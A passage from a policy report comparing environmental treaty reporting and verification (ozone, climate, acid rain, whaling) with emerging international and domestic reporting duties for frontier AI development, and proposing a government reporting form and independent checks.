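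Countries file nearly all the required reports, but some figures need correcting and others miss the deadline. Eritrea, Mozambique, Namibia, Sri Lanka, Uganda and Zambia appeared to have exceeded a limit in 2024 and later sent corrected data. Six countries that had recently joined the HFC amendment missed the deadline for their baseline figures, which they have to supply only once.

### What an empty cell means

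All eight parties that left cells blank for 2024 meant zero, but an analyst who always reads blanks that way will also record zero for a country that forgot to measure something. UNEP notes that the number of parties leaving blanks has hardly changed since about 2018, though it was much higher before. Since parties have been reporting annually for more than three decades, the remaining blanks are probably due more to the form than to the people filling it in.

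Climate negotiators found a simple remedy. In the tables for greenhouse gas inventories, a compiler who has no number must enter a code that gives the reason:

- NO: the activity does not occur in the country
- NE: the activity occurs, but nobody has estimated the emissions
- IE: the figure is included elsewhere in the tables
- C: the figure is confidential

Online forms can also reject empty cells or flag unlikely numbers immediately. About two-thirds of the parties that had reported by October 2025 used the ozone secretariat's online system. The treaty's fund, which collects its own data from developing countries, officially launched a separate online system in 2025. Its staff say that countries now submit fewer errors because they can see their own trends and mistakes. The countries that switched first may have been better organised, so some of that improvement might have happened without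 the new system.

Many refrigerants are blends of several HFCs, and countries may report a blend one way to the fund and another way to the ozone secretariat. The fund's staff still find it hard to reconcile the two sets of figures, and neither system can solve the problem alone. A shared definition would have been easy to adopt at the start, but changing definitions now would make new figures no longer comparable with those from earlier years.

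### Climate reports under the Paris Agreement

Biennial transparency reports are much larger. Each party to the Paris Agreement must submit one every two years, with a greenhouse gas inventory, its progress towards its climate target, information on adapting to climate change, and figures on the money and other support it has given or received. The first were due by 31 December 2024, according to *Lessons learned from the first Biennial Transparency Reports* by PATPA, a partnership that helps countries prepare the reports.

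Parties report much of the content in common tables. One set covers the inventory, with a row for each source of emissions and a column for each gas. Another covers progress and support. To track its target, a party chooses an indicator, such as total emissions or the share of renewable power, and reports its starting, latest and target values. The tables show whether a party is getting closer to its target, but they don't make targets comparable across parties, because each party sets its own.

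Governments took years to agree on these rules. According to C2ES's *The Enhanced Transparency Framework*, they settled most of the reporting guidance at the 2018 climate conference, finished the tables in 2021 and agreed the last provisions, on carbon trading, in November 2024, weeks before the first reports were due.

The same rules apply to rich and poor countries, with some flexibility for developing countries that need it. Such a country may, for instance, report three greenhouse gases instead of seven, or submit an inventory whose latest year is three years old instead of two. It decides for itself whether it needs this flexibility, but it must say which provisions it is using, explain what it cannot yet do and estimate when it will improve. In the reporting tables, the code FX marks gaps that reflect limited capacity. The least developed countries and small island states may submit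 reports at their own discretion.

Sustainability Magazine's *COP30* reports that 109 countries, accounting for about 75% of the world's 2020 emissions, had filed by the 2025 conference. The latest count is 140 as of 17 November 2026, a little over 70% of the parties. That count comes from the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft for the Antalya conference that governments never adopted. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the draft, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya Pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for insisting on such references.

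The collapse did not change the duty to report. The draft only encouraged parties to file, and earlier decisions set the deadline of 31 December 2026 for the second reports. About fifty parties will reach that deadline without having filed a first report, although this is lawful for many of the poorest.

*The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework*, from the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability, calls the first round a solid start. That seems fair for a new system with long reports, but the record is weaker than the ozone treaty's, where the filing rate had reached 98% within a month of the deadline.

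For some purposes, the share of activity that reports cover is a better measure than the number of parties that file. The 109 early reports came from just over half the parties but covered three-quarters of emissions. Frontier AI is even more concentrated, so a system that received reports from 150 countries, but not from the United States or China, would have a good filing rate and still miss most of the relevant activity.

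### Why some reports arrive and others don't

Most environmental treaties have done worse than these two. Raustiala compared ten of them in 2001 and found that reporting rates were low, often under 50%. Developing countries in particular struggled to prepare the reports, and there was concern that the burden was growing. Where a treaty had no process for reviewing implementation, the secretariat generally collected and circulated the reports with little or no analysis.

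Four explanations seem plausible: specific duties, short forms, paid staff, and usefulness to the government that reports. Comparisons between treaties can't separate them well, because the ozone treaty has an advantage on all four. Article 9 of the same treaty offers a better test, because it contains a much less successful reporting duty. It requires each party to summarise every two years what it has done to promote research, development and public awareness. At the July 2026 committee meeting, the secretariat announced only one new summary, from Lithuania, covering 2020–2021.

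The same governments owe both reports to the same secretariat, and often the same officials handle both. Nearly all governments file the annual data, but few submit the summaries. Length can't explain the difference, since a summary of activities could be a page or two, while the annual data take a year of licensing to assemble. Climate reports, which can run to hundreds of pages, also arrive far more often than their length alone would predict.

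Specificity is a better explanation. It is clear whether a party has supplied its tonnage of HFC-134a, whereas almost anything would pass as a summary of activities. The annual data also have consequences, because the committee uses them to decide whether a party has kept to its limits. The comparison can't show which difference matters more, and the two may work together, since the committee needs an exact figure to decide a case.

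Staffing is the most important reason for the gap between ozone and climate reporting. The ozone treaty's fund has long helped pay for national ozone offices in developing countries. In a decision at the 2025 climate conference, countries acknowledged continuing problems with institutional capacity, technical expertise, data systems and resources. A group of experts under the climate convention and its partner organisations ran three regional workshops in 2026 to help developing countries prepare better reports (UNFCCC, *Regional hands-on training workshops of the Consultative Group of Experts*, 2026). But a lack of money doesn't fully explain poor reporting, since Iceland, one of the richest countries in the world, was late with a very short ozone report.

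There is less evidence on usefulness, but it supports the same conclusion. A developing country's ozone data affect the help it gets from the fund, and officials can see their own consumption trends in the online system. The climate reports have a smaller audience. The Maryland researchers found that the public stage of review, in which governments question one another, had drawn far less attention than its designers expected. If that continues, ministries with few staff may reasonably decide to delay their next report.

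An AI reporting system should therefore have a few precisely defined fields, a named office to fill them in and a body that visibly uses the results. These features would help more than shortening the reports.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The closest equivalent to regular international reporting on AI is voluntary reporting by companies. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, agreed the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire to monitor how companies apply the code. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

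The original form had 39 open questions in seven sections, on subjects from finding risks and securing models to labelling AI-generated content. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues studied the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed others. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten also gave details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Some wrote as developers and others as users of someone else's AI, and several marked many questions "not applicable".

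Companies told the researchers that preparing a report had been useful internally, which supports the idea that people file reports that help them. The reports were less useful to outsiders, because two companies could both answer a question honestly without showing which had tested its models more thoroughly. An ozone form that asked "how do you manage refrigerants?" would have the same problem. The open questions let very different organisations take part, as Bogen and colleagues point out, but they also made the answers harder to compare.

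The OECD released version 2.0 of the Hiroshima AI reporting framework on 28 May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), the new version has a simpler structure, distinguishes model developers from companies that build applications or use them, covers newer technology such as AI agents, and links to a catalogue of safety tools. The main aim was to bring in more organisations, especially small ones. The form takes three to four hours to complete, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

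More than fifty organisations pledged to use the new version, but by the end of November 2026 only about twenty of them had a new report on the OECD website. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were among those that did not. The site listed 35 reports for 2026 in all. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed in both 2025 and 2026, while Meta and the Chinese developers filed in neither year. No French organisation filed in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France chaired the G7 and hosted the launch. This suggests that a host government can persuade organisations to file, though the effect may fade when another country takes over the chair.

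Reports are meant to be annual. By the end of November, about 16 of the 25 reports from 2025 had been followed by a new one, which is a decent rate for a voluntary scheme in its second year. But the scheme's growth has come largely from organisations that don't train frontier models, and the list now includes a Paris transport operator and a South Korean preparatory school. Their reports may be useful to customers, but governments can learn almost nothing from them about the most capable systems.

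Under the pilot rules for version 2.0, OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not check whether the answers are true. They can remove an organisation from the list of participants if it stops reporting or supplies inaccurate information, but someone else would have to discover the inaccuracy. Organisations have to leave out anything confidential because the OECD publishes reports in full, so training compute, unreleased models and detailed test results are unlikely to appear, even if the form asks for them.

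### The Council of Europe's reporting duty

A treaty could instead require governments to report. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Article 24 requires each party to report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it has applied the treaty to public bodies and private companies. The parties will decide the format and timetable later.

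The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU in May. If there were four more ratifications by mid-January 2027, the treaty would take effect on 1 May 2027 and the first reports would be due by 1 May 2029.

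Even then, the reports might contain little about frontier development. The treaty excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet "made available for use", unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A powerful model used only inside the company that built it could fall outside the duty to report, depending on how the parties read "made available". Under a separate article, parties are to exchange information on risks that arise in research, but only "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the government holding the information.

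Article 24 is also closer to the ozone treaty's Article 9 than to that treaty's data report. A government could satisfy Article 24 by describing its laws and programmes. The parties have not yet fixed the report format, so they could still add a few numerical fields, which would be far easier than amending the treaty.

### What developers owe to governments

The most detailed regular duties are in domestic law. They differ in what triggers a report and in who receives it.

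| Place | What a frontier developer provides | Recipient | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notice that a model meets the compute threshold; for companies that signed the EU's code of practice, a safety framework and a report on each covered model | The European Commission's AI Office | Notice within two weeks; framework assessed yearly; reports on the most capable models generally updated every six months |
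| California | A summary of catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| New York | Safety disclosures broadly similar to California's | An office in the state's financial regulator | From 1 January 2027 |
| China | A security assessment and registration for public generative AI services | The Cyberspace Administration | Before launch, with no equivalent fixed cycle for frontier development |

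California's quarterly summary is the closest to what an international system would need, because it is due on a regular schedule and covers models that the public cannot use. Very few companies have to produce it, since it applies only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. It summarizes each company's own assessments, so two developers can measure risk differently and both comply. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and review it every year.

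The EU's code is more detailed but voluntary. A company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it is meeting its duties under the AI Act. China's registration system gives officials a look at a service before the public gets it, which neither American state requires, but a laboratory could train and use a model internally for months without reaching the point of registration. (All four places also have rules on reporting accidents and other incidents, which work differently from regular reports.)

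### The missing link between governments

Importers of ozone-depleting substances report to a national office, which reports to the treaty secretariat. For AI, a few governments have set up only the first step, in which companies report to government. OpenAI or Anthropic may send a risk summary to California and a model report to the EU, but neither recipient has to pass anything on to Japan, India or China. No government is currently required to report regularly to other states on frontier AI development within its borders.

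This matters most to governments without a frontier developer of their own, but it also matters between rivals. The American and Chinese governments could each know much about their own laboratories and still have to guess about the other's. They will usually overestimate, since an official who underestimates a rival faces worse consequences than one who overestimates it.

Reporting is more complicated in a federal system such as the US, because California can't become a party to a treaty. The US government would have to collect the figures itself or get them from the state. The EU would have less difficulty, because it can join treaties in its own right and its AI Office already receives the reports.

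The first version of the report could be short. The fields below are based on the units discussed earlier and on information that developers already compile for regulators or for their own use.

| Field | What the government enters |
|---|---|
| Responsible office | Name, contact and the period covered |
| Frontier developers | Number of companies above the reporting threshold |
| Chips | AI chips in data centres on its territory, by type, with the home country of the main users |
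| Training runs | Number above 10^25 FLOP begun or finished, with an estimate and range for each and a note on whether it includes later training |
| Internal models | Number of models above the threshold in use inside companies but unreleased, and the date such use began |
| Capability tests | For each of those models, the tests run, who ran them and the result as a broad band |
| AI's share of AI research | Each company's own measure, its definition and the change since the last report |
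| Safeguards | Material changes to companies' safety frameworks |
| Incidents | Number reported in the period, with reference numbers for separate incident reports |
| Law | New thresholds, exemptions or reporting rules |

Every cell in an AI reporting table would need a number or a code, as in the climate tables. The codes "confidential" and "not estimated" would be especially useful. They would show whether a government knows how many unreleased models its companies are using but won't disclose the number, or has never asked. Other states would respond differently in each case.

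The code "included elsewhere" would deal with companies that work across borders. Suppose an American company trains a model in a data centre in the Gulf. The host country reports the chips, because its officials can visit the building. The United States reports the training run, because the company's records are there. The host enters "included elsewhere" in its own field for training runs, so nobody counts the run twice.

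Confidentiality will be the hardest point to negotiate, because a country with a single frontier developer would disclose that company's figures by publishing a total. The report could have a public version with broad bands, such as "between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP", and a restricted version with exact estimates. Some governments will refuse to send even the restricted version to a body that includes their rivals. A report from them with several cells marked "confidential" would still be better than none, since it would show which facts they hold.

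The ozone timetable would be much too slow for AI. If AI reports covered a calendar year and were due the following September, other governments could wait twenty months to learn of a training run that finished in January. Governments could instead submit the counts of chips, runs and internal models every three months, on the same cycle as California's summaries, and the entries on law and safeguards once a year. Most would have little to report and could return a form of zeros in an afternoon, provided that someone had first checked whether any large data centres had opened in the country.

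## Checking reports against independent measurements

Other governments can tell whether a report that lists only zeros is accurate only if they have independent measurements, meaning data that do not come from the party or company under review. Environmental treaties get such data by measuring the air, comparing one country's trade records with another's, and putting observers where the activity takes place. The results have varied widely. Scientists detected secret production of a banned chemical from air samples taken thousands of kilometres away, but Soviet whalers filed false catch figures for more than twenty years before foreign observers boarded their ships.

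### Europe's shared air monitoring

Parties to the 1979 convention on long-range air pollution run a joint programme called EMEP, the European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme. A country with acid rain could measure the sulphur in its own rainwater, but it couldn't tell from that which neighbour the sulphur had come from.

EMEP combines three kinds of information. Governments report their emissions each year. Staff at monitoring stations across Europe sample the air and rain using the same methods, so scientists can compare readings from different countries. Modellers then use the reported emissions and weather records in a computer model to calculate how much of each pollutant should have reached each station.

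Suppose the model predicts 4 micrograms of sulphate per cubic metre at several stations downwind of one country, but the instruments record 6. The country may have under-reported its emissions, or the model or the instruments may be wrong. If the gap appears at many stations, and only when the wind blows from that country, under-reporting becomes the most likely explanation.

Under a 1984 protocol, the parties share the cost of EMEP's central work, while each country pays for its own stations. This gives small countries access to modelling they could not afford alone, and no single government can end the programme by withdrawing its money. Satellites now add another source of data. World Emission (2026), a project funded by the European Space Agency, estimates emissions from satellite readings, compares them with national inventories and holds workshops every six months for the agencies that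 compile those inventories.

### The missing CFC-11

Most ozone-depleting gases mix throughout the atmosphere, so a few remote stations can track the world total. Two networks do this, one run by the US agency NOAA and the other by an international group called AGAGE, which has measured continuously since 1978. Their most important discovery concerned CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam.

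The parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed to end CFC production by 2010, and reported production of CFC-11 had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam still leaked the gas, but the leaks should have shrunk each year, so scientists expected the concentration in the air to fall faster and faster. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the decline had instead slowed. The concentration fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from 2015 to 2017.

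Natural processes destroy roughly 1.7% of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere each year. If the concentration falls by less than that, new emissions must have made up the difference.

- 2002–2012: the air held about 248 parts per trillion, so about 4.3 disappeared each year. The concentration fell by 2.1, so emissions added 2.2.
- 2015–2017: the air held about 230 parts per trillion, so about 4.0 disappeared each year. The concentration fell by 1.0, so emissions added 3.0.

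One part per trillion is about 23,000 tonnes of CFC-11, which gives emissions of about 51,000 tonnes a year in the first period and 69,000 in the second. Montzka and colleagues used a fuller model and estimated 54,000 and 67,000 tonnes, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or about 25%.

They then looked for other explanations. Changes in the winds of the upper atmosphere could slow the destruction of the gas, and simulations suggested that the true increase in emissions might be as little as half the estimate. But winds could not explain the whole increase. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by 50%, and in the simulations this happened only when emissions rose. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall together with industrial gases carried from eastern Asia, which it had not done before 2012.

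Old foam was also an unlikely source, because it would have had to leak twice as fast as it had fifteen years earlier. If the demolition of old buildings were responsible, emissions should have risen first in rich countries, which used most of the gas in the 1970s, but American emissions were falling. The remaining explanation was unreported new production.

The remote stations could not show where the CFC-11 was coming from. Scientists therefore used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which are close enough to China to detect plumes of polluted air, and traced the plumes backwards with several models of air movement. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) attributed at least 40 to 60% of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and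 Hebei. The location matched evidence from the ground. The Environmental Investigation Agency recalls in *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* that its investigators had found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 in China's foam industry in 2018.

China inspected factories in late 2018 and 2019 and announced stricter enforcement. Emissions then fell quickly:

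| Period | Eastern China, tonnes of CFC-11 a year | World, tonnes of CFC-11 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 7,200 | 56,000 |
| 2014–2017 (China), 2014–2018 (world) | about 15,000 | 69,000 |
| 2019 | 5,000 | 52,000 |

Scientists later corrected the global figures for changes in the winds. The figures are uncertain by about 10,000 tonnes, but the fall between 2018 and 2019 is much clearer than the level in any one year. Eastern China accounted for around 60% of the decline, with a wide margin of error, and nobody has identified the source of the rest.

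Publishing the discovery in May 2018 probably helped stop the illegal production, but some factories may have cut back earlier. Emissions in eastern China of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 had started to fall a year or two before emissions of CFC-11 itself.

The case also shows two limits of atmospheric monitoring. The increase began around 2013, more than five years before the finding was published. The stations also measured what escaped into the air, not what factories made. Foam holds most of its CFC-11 for decades, so scientists could estimate only that secret production was between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year. Inspectors in China found far less than even the low end of that range, and without the air samples, their findings would have looked like a small local problem.

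### Where the stations are missing

Scientists found the Chinese emissions because they already had instruments on nearby islands. A station should ideally be within about 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres of the source, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Enhancing the atmospheric regional monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol*, but much of the world has no station that close.

The gap matters for HFC-23, a waste gas that some countries report generating but not emitting. *Expanding the Watch*, a World Meteorological Organization article by Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero (2026), reports that air measurements put global emissions in 2023 at about 14,200 tonnes, while known sources and reported destruction imply between 1,600 and 3,700 tonnes. The discrepancy has persisted for years. Some reports must be wrong or some sources unknown, but the measurements alone do not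 show which factories are responsible.

The parties have begun to add stations. The Ozone Secretariat's *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol* (2026) lists ten locations where stations would fill the main gaps and gives priority to five regions: southern Asia, South-East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East, and central and southern South America. Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam had expressed interest by July 2026. Scientists had also consulted officials in India and Saudi Arabia, but neither country had yet come forward.

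In June 2026, the committee that manages the treaty's fund set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects in developing countries and $1.8 million to keep another three planned stations running. Under the terms in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision taken by the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), the fund will contribute to running costs for up to five years. A host government must commit to open data and return the equipment if the station closes or stops sharing its measurements. The data condition is sensible, because a station would not be independent if its host could withhold awkward readings.

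New stations will take time. Staff first fill flasks with air twice a week for about six months to see whether the site is suitable, and they may collect data for up to two years before installing instruments that measure continuously. Meanwhile, parts of the existing system are wearing out or closing. Dulguerov and colleagues describe ageing instruments for measuring the ozone layer itself and the closure of a calibration centre in Japan that served Asia and the south-west Pacific. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the same organisation's warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing.

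### Matching exports with imports

Trade records give treaty officials a cheaper way to check reports, because the exporting and importing governments both record the same shipment. For 2024, according to UNEP, exporting countries named the destination of 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals and HFCs they reported exporting, and importing countries named the source of 72% of their imports. The ozone secretariat compiles both sets of figures and offers each government the figures its trading partners reported.

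Suppose country A reports exporting 100 tonnes of HFC-134a to country B, which reports importing only 60 tonnes from A. The treaty gives this gas a weight of 1,430, so B's imports come to 85,800 tonnes of CO2 equivalent by its own figures and 143,000 by A's. If B neither makes nor exports HFCs and has a limit of 100,000, it has complied by its own figures but not by A's.

The difference may have an innocent explanation. A ship may have left A in December and reached B in January, the cargo may have passed through B's port on its way to a third country, or one government may have recorded a blend where the other recorded its ingredients. But an importer may have brought the gas in without a licence, or companies in A may have exaggerated their exports, which would lower A's reported consumption. To find the cause, officials compare the documents for individual shipments. If A's documents prove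 that 100 tonnes arrived for sale in B, but B's licences cover only 60, B has probably found smuggling.

If B instead reports buying 100 tonnes and A reports selling only 60, A should check for unlicensed exports or unreported production.

The system's weak point is its reliance on governments to compare the figures. In May 2026, the secretariat sent export data to all 161 parties that exporters had named as destinations. For import data, it invited 71 parties named as sources to request the figures, and only 25 did. A government with few customs staff may have no time to investigate, and one that profits from the trade may not want to. With little extra effort, the secretariat could send the import data to everyone as well and list the largest mismatches.

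Matching import and export records also covers only goods that cross a border. CFC-11 that factories sold to foam makers in their own country would not have appeared in either set of records.

### Soviet whaling and observers on board

Some activities, such as whaling, can't be checked against atmospheric measurements or customs records. From the late 1940s, the Soviet Union sent factory ships to the Antarctic and the North Pacific, where their crews killed protected species, undersized whales and mothers with calves. Soviet officials then gave the International Whaling Commission false totals. The biologists Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham used surviving Soviet records to estimate that the fleets killed about 534,000 whales worldwide in the twentieth century and failed to report nearly 179,000 of them. The Soviet Union reported catching fewer than 3,000 humpback whales in the Southern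 Hemisphere but took more than 48,000.

The whaling convention required at least two inspectors on each factory ship, and Soviet ships carried them, but each government appointed and paid its own. The Soviet inspectors worked for the same state that set the fleet's production targets, so their presence hardly made the government's reports more credible.

In the early 1960s, whalers working from the coasts of Australia and New Zealand ran out of humpbacks far sooner than the reported catches could explain. The shortfall showed that the reported catches were wrong but, as with HFC-23 today, it did not show who had falsified the figures.

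Whaling countries negotiated for years over international observers and began exchanging them only in 1972. Most of the large-scale illegal whaling then stopped, although some false reporting continued in the North Pacific. The full scale of the fraud emerged after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the biologist Alexey Yablokov made it public in 1993 and former fleet scientists produced records they had kept. Those scientists had known about the fraud for decades but had no safe way to tell anyone outside the country.

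Placing an observer from another state is expensive and politically awkward, but the whaling case suggests that observers' independence matters more than their number. This lesson is especially relevant to AI, because outsiders can see about as little of a laboratory's unreleased models as they could of a factory ship in the Southern Ocean in 1960.

### Checks for an AI reporting form

No single method would cover everything on the government reporting form outlined in the previous section. The main entries would need different checks:

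| Entry on the form | Possible independent check | Closest environmental equivalent | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Sales and customs records; counts by inspectors | Matching of exports and imports | Possible now where companies and states grant access |
| Large data centres | Satellite images; electricity records | Air monitoring | Possible now for large sites |
| Training runs | Records of chip use, with samples repeated elsewhere | None | Needs research |
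| Released models | Tests by outsiders | Air monitoring | Possible now |
| Unreleased models | Supervised tests; interviews; staff disclosures | Observers on ships | Partly possible, with uncertain reliability |
| AI's share of AI research | Interviews; staff disclosures | Observers on ships | Possible now, with uncertain reliability |

Three studies provide most of the detail. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods and sorts them by how much cooperation they need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how states could locate chips, rule out large training runs and confirm test results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 18 experts and sets out six layers of verification that would back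 one another up. All three focus on agreements that restrict AI and on states with strong reasons to cheat. A treaty that only required reports could start with less verification, since a mistaken figure would do less harm than a hidden breach of a ban.

### Chips, buildings and electricity

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced AI chips, and a developer can spread a training run over several sites, so officials may learn less from a list of buildings than from a list of chips. They could compare the records that manufacturers, exporters, customs officers and data centre owners each keep.

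A chip, unlike a cylinder of refrigerant, stays in use for years, so the comparison would have to add up deliveries over time. Suppose manufacturers have delivered 50,000 AI chips to buyers in a country since 2023 and owners have scrapped 2,000. If the government's form lists 41,000, then 7,000 are unaccounted for. They may be in a warehouse, in small installations below the reporting threshold or in an undeclared data centre.

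The US programme for monitoring arms exports, Blue Lantern, is a precedent for checking trade across borders. US officials check some buyers before granting a licence and check on some of the goods after delivery. But if a country makes its own chips and installs them at home, there will be no customs records to compare with its reports. Its figures would have to come from the factories, and other states would need some access to those factories before they could rely on the figures.

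Satellites can help confirm which large data centres exist. Wasil, Reed and colleagues point out that commercial images can show details less than a metre across, including cooling equipment, and that infrared cameras can pick up the heat from chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to assess what states tell it and to plan inspections. Baker and colleagues see such images only as a supplement to more robust methods. Both assessments are reasonable, because an image can confirm that a declared site exists and is about the right size but can't prove that a government's list is complete.

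A site's electricity use gives a rough estimate of how many chips it could run. If a data centre draws 150 megawatts, and each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site has enough power for about 100,000 chips. A report of 60,000 would then be worth questioning. Economists have similarly checked China's official growth figures against its energy use. The chip estimate depends heavily on the efficiency of the chips and cooling. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to distinguish training from other work by power use alone when a state is trying to conceal the training.

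### Accounting for chip time

To check a reported figure for training runs, reviewers would have to know how the chips had been used. Scher and Thiergart, like Baker and colleagues, propose that the operator keep a register of this use and that reviewers test whether the entries are true. Everyone would then work out whether the unexplained chip time would have been enough for a large training run.

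Over 90 days, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. Suppose the register shows:

- 130 million chip-hours spent answering users' requests
- 60 million spent on declared training runs
- 20 million idle or under repair

That leaves 6 million chip-hours unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier example, the chips could have performed about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. A single run that used all of it would have stayed below 10^25 FLOP. Reviewers would also need to add the unexplained time at every other site, because a run can span more than one.

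Confirming the register is harder than doing the arithmetic. One proposed method is to repeat small samples of the declared work on other chips and check that the results agree. This requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak a company's code, data or models. Scher and Thiergart call this requirement "a tall order".

Monitoring devices could reduce the need for access. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside chips that would record the chips' activity, devices that would intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that would measure power use. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections of small groups of chips, so that each group can send text to users but can't exchange the much larger amounts of data that a joint training run requires. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology. They also estimate that engineers could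 develop and test one kind of secure processor in under two years and then attach it to existing chips.

They think most of the other technical methods would take years of research. Baker and colleagues are more confident that states could eventually have six working layers, but they expect that determined states could evade the chip-based and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. They also warn that the devices could expose secrets or concentrate power in whoever controls them. Governments that want the option of using such tools in a future agreement would need to pay for trials well before they negotiate it.

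### Testing released models

Once a company releases a model, outsiders can test it without asking a government for permission. Such testing is the closest AI equivalent to air sampling, and outsiders could use it to check the capability bands on a reporting form. If a government placed a model in the lowest band for cyberattack skills, and several independent groups found that it could break into well-defended networks, the government would have to explain the difference.

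A poor result is harder to interpret. The testers may not have found the best way to use the model, so their score is better evidence of what it can do than of what it can't. They also need to know that the model they tested is the one in the report, since companies often update their public services.

Scher and Thiergart discuss a possible solution called a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only software both sides have approved. A developer could let reviewers test a model there without handing it over, and the system could confirm that the same model was in use elsewhere. Simple versions may be available soon, but existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-equipped state.

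A jointly funded body modelled on EMEP could do much of this work. It could buy satellite images, collect electricity and trade data, and test every major released model by the same methods. Governments of countries without a frontier developer would gain the most. The body could begin with public information while governments were still arguing over access to anything else.

### Inspectors and insiders

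The least technical methods are the closest to ready. Scher and Thiergart observe that international inspectors could visit declared data centres now, count the chips and install cameras to show whether any leave. The obstacle is political, because governments have to let the inspectors in. For routine reports, occasional visits to a few randomly chosen sites would probably be enough to discourage careless figures, and would be much easier for governments to accept than permanent monitoring.

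Engineers and managers know far more about the models running on chips than inspectors would learn by counting the chips. Baker and colleagues list staff interviews and whistleblower programmes among the layers of verification that need relatively little preparation. Whether these work depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are to those responsible.

Financial regulators have shown that rewards and legal protection can encourage people to report wrongdoing. Under an American programme created in 2010, people who report breaches of securities law can receive between 10 and 30% of the resulting penalties. Wasil, Reed and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which information from three whistleblowers led to a $415 million settlement with the investment firm Merrill Lynch and $83 million in awards for the three. The government that protected them had authority over their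 employer. But an engineer who reported a secret state project to a foreign body might face prison, and the Soviet whaling scientists were in roughly that position.

Staff disclosures would work best where a company had misled its own government, and much less well where the government itself was hiding something. Regular private interviews with every employee could help a little, because attending one would not mark anyone out as an informer. An AI treaty could require each party to protect people who expose false figures, and to let them contact the international body directly if the national office ignored them.

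### What outside checks cannot see

Inspectors could not tell from satellite images, electricity bills or customs records whether a data centre was running an unreleased model or serving customers. Only the developer's records, supervised access to the model or the people who worked with it could show that such a model existed and what it could do. A treaty covering unreleased models would therefore depend more heavily on honest reporting than the ozone treaty ever has.

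Advances in algorithms are even harder to detect. A better training method may begin as a few pages of code, and a laboratory that finds one can get more capability from the chips it already has. Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification because it steadily weakens any check that relies on counting hardware. If compute needs halved every year, as in the earlier illustration, the unexplained chip time in the example above would be enough after about three and a half years to train a model as capable as today's 10^26 FLOP models. To keep the same level of assurance, reviewers would have to accept less unexplained time each year, even if every chip count were correct.

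## Expert and peer review of reports

Independent measurements can test only some of the entries in a report. For the rest, someone has to read the party's documents, ask officials how they reached their figures and judge whether the answers make sense. Treaty bodies call this expert review when specialists do it and peer review when other governments do. Under the Paris Agreement, a team of experts examines each party's biennial report, and other governments then question the party in public.

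### The Paris review, step by step

Under the UNFCCC rules adopted in 2018, governments and some international organisations nominate expert reviewers to a roster. Each expert must complete a training programme before serving, and serves as an individual, not as a government representative. The secretariat picks each team so that its members' skills match the contents of the report. Two lead reviewers run the team, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The same team can't review a party twice in a row.

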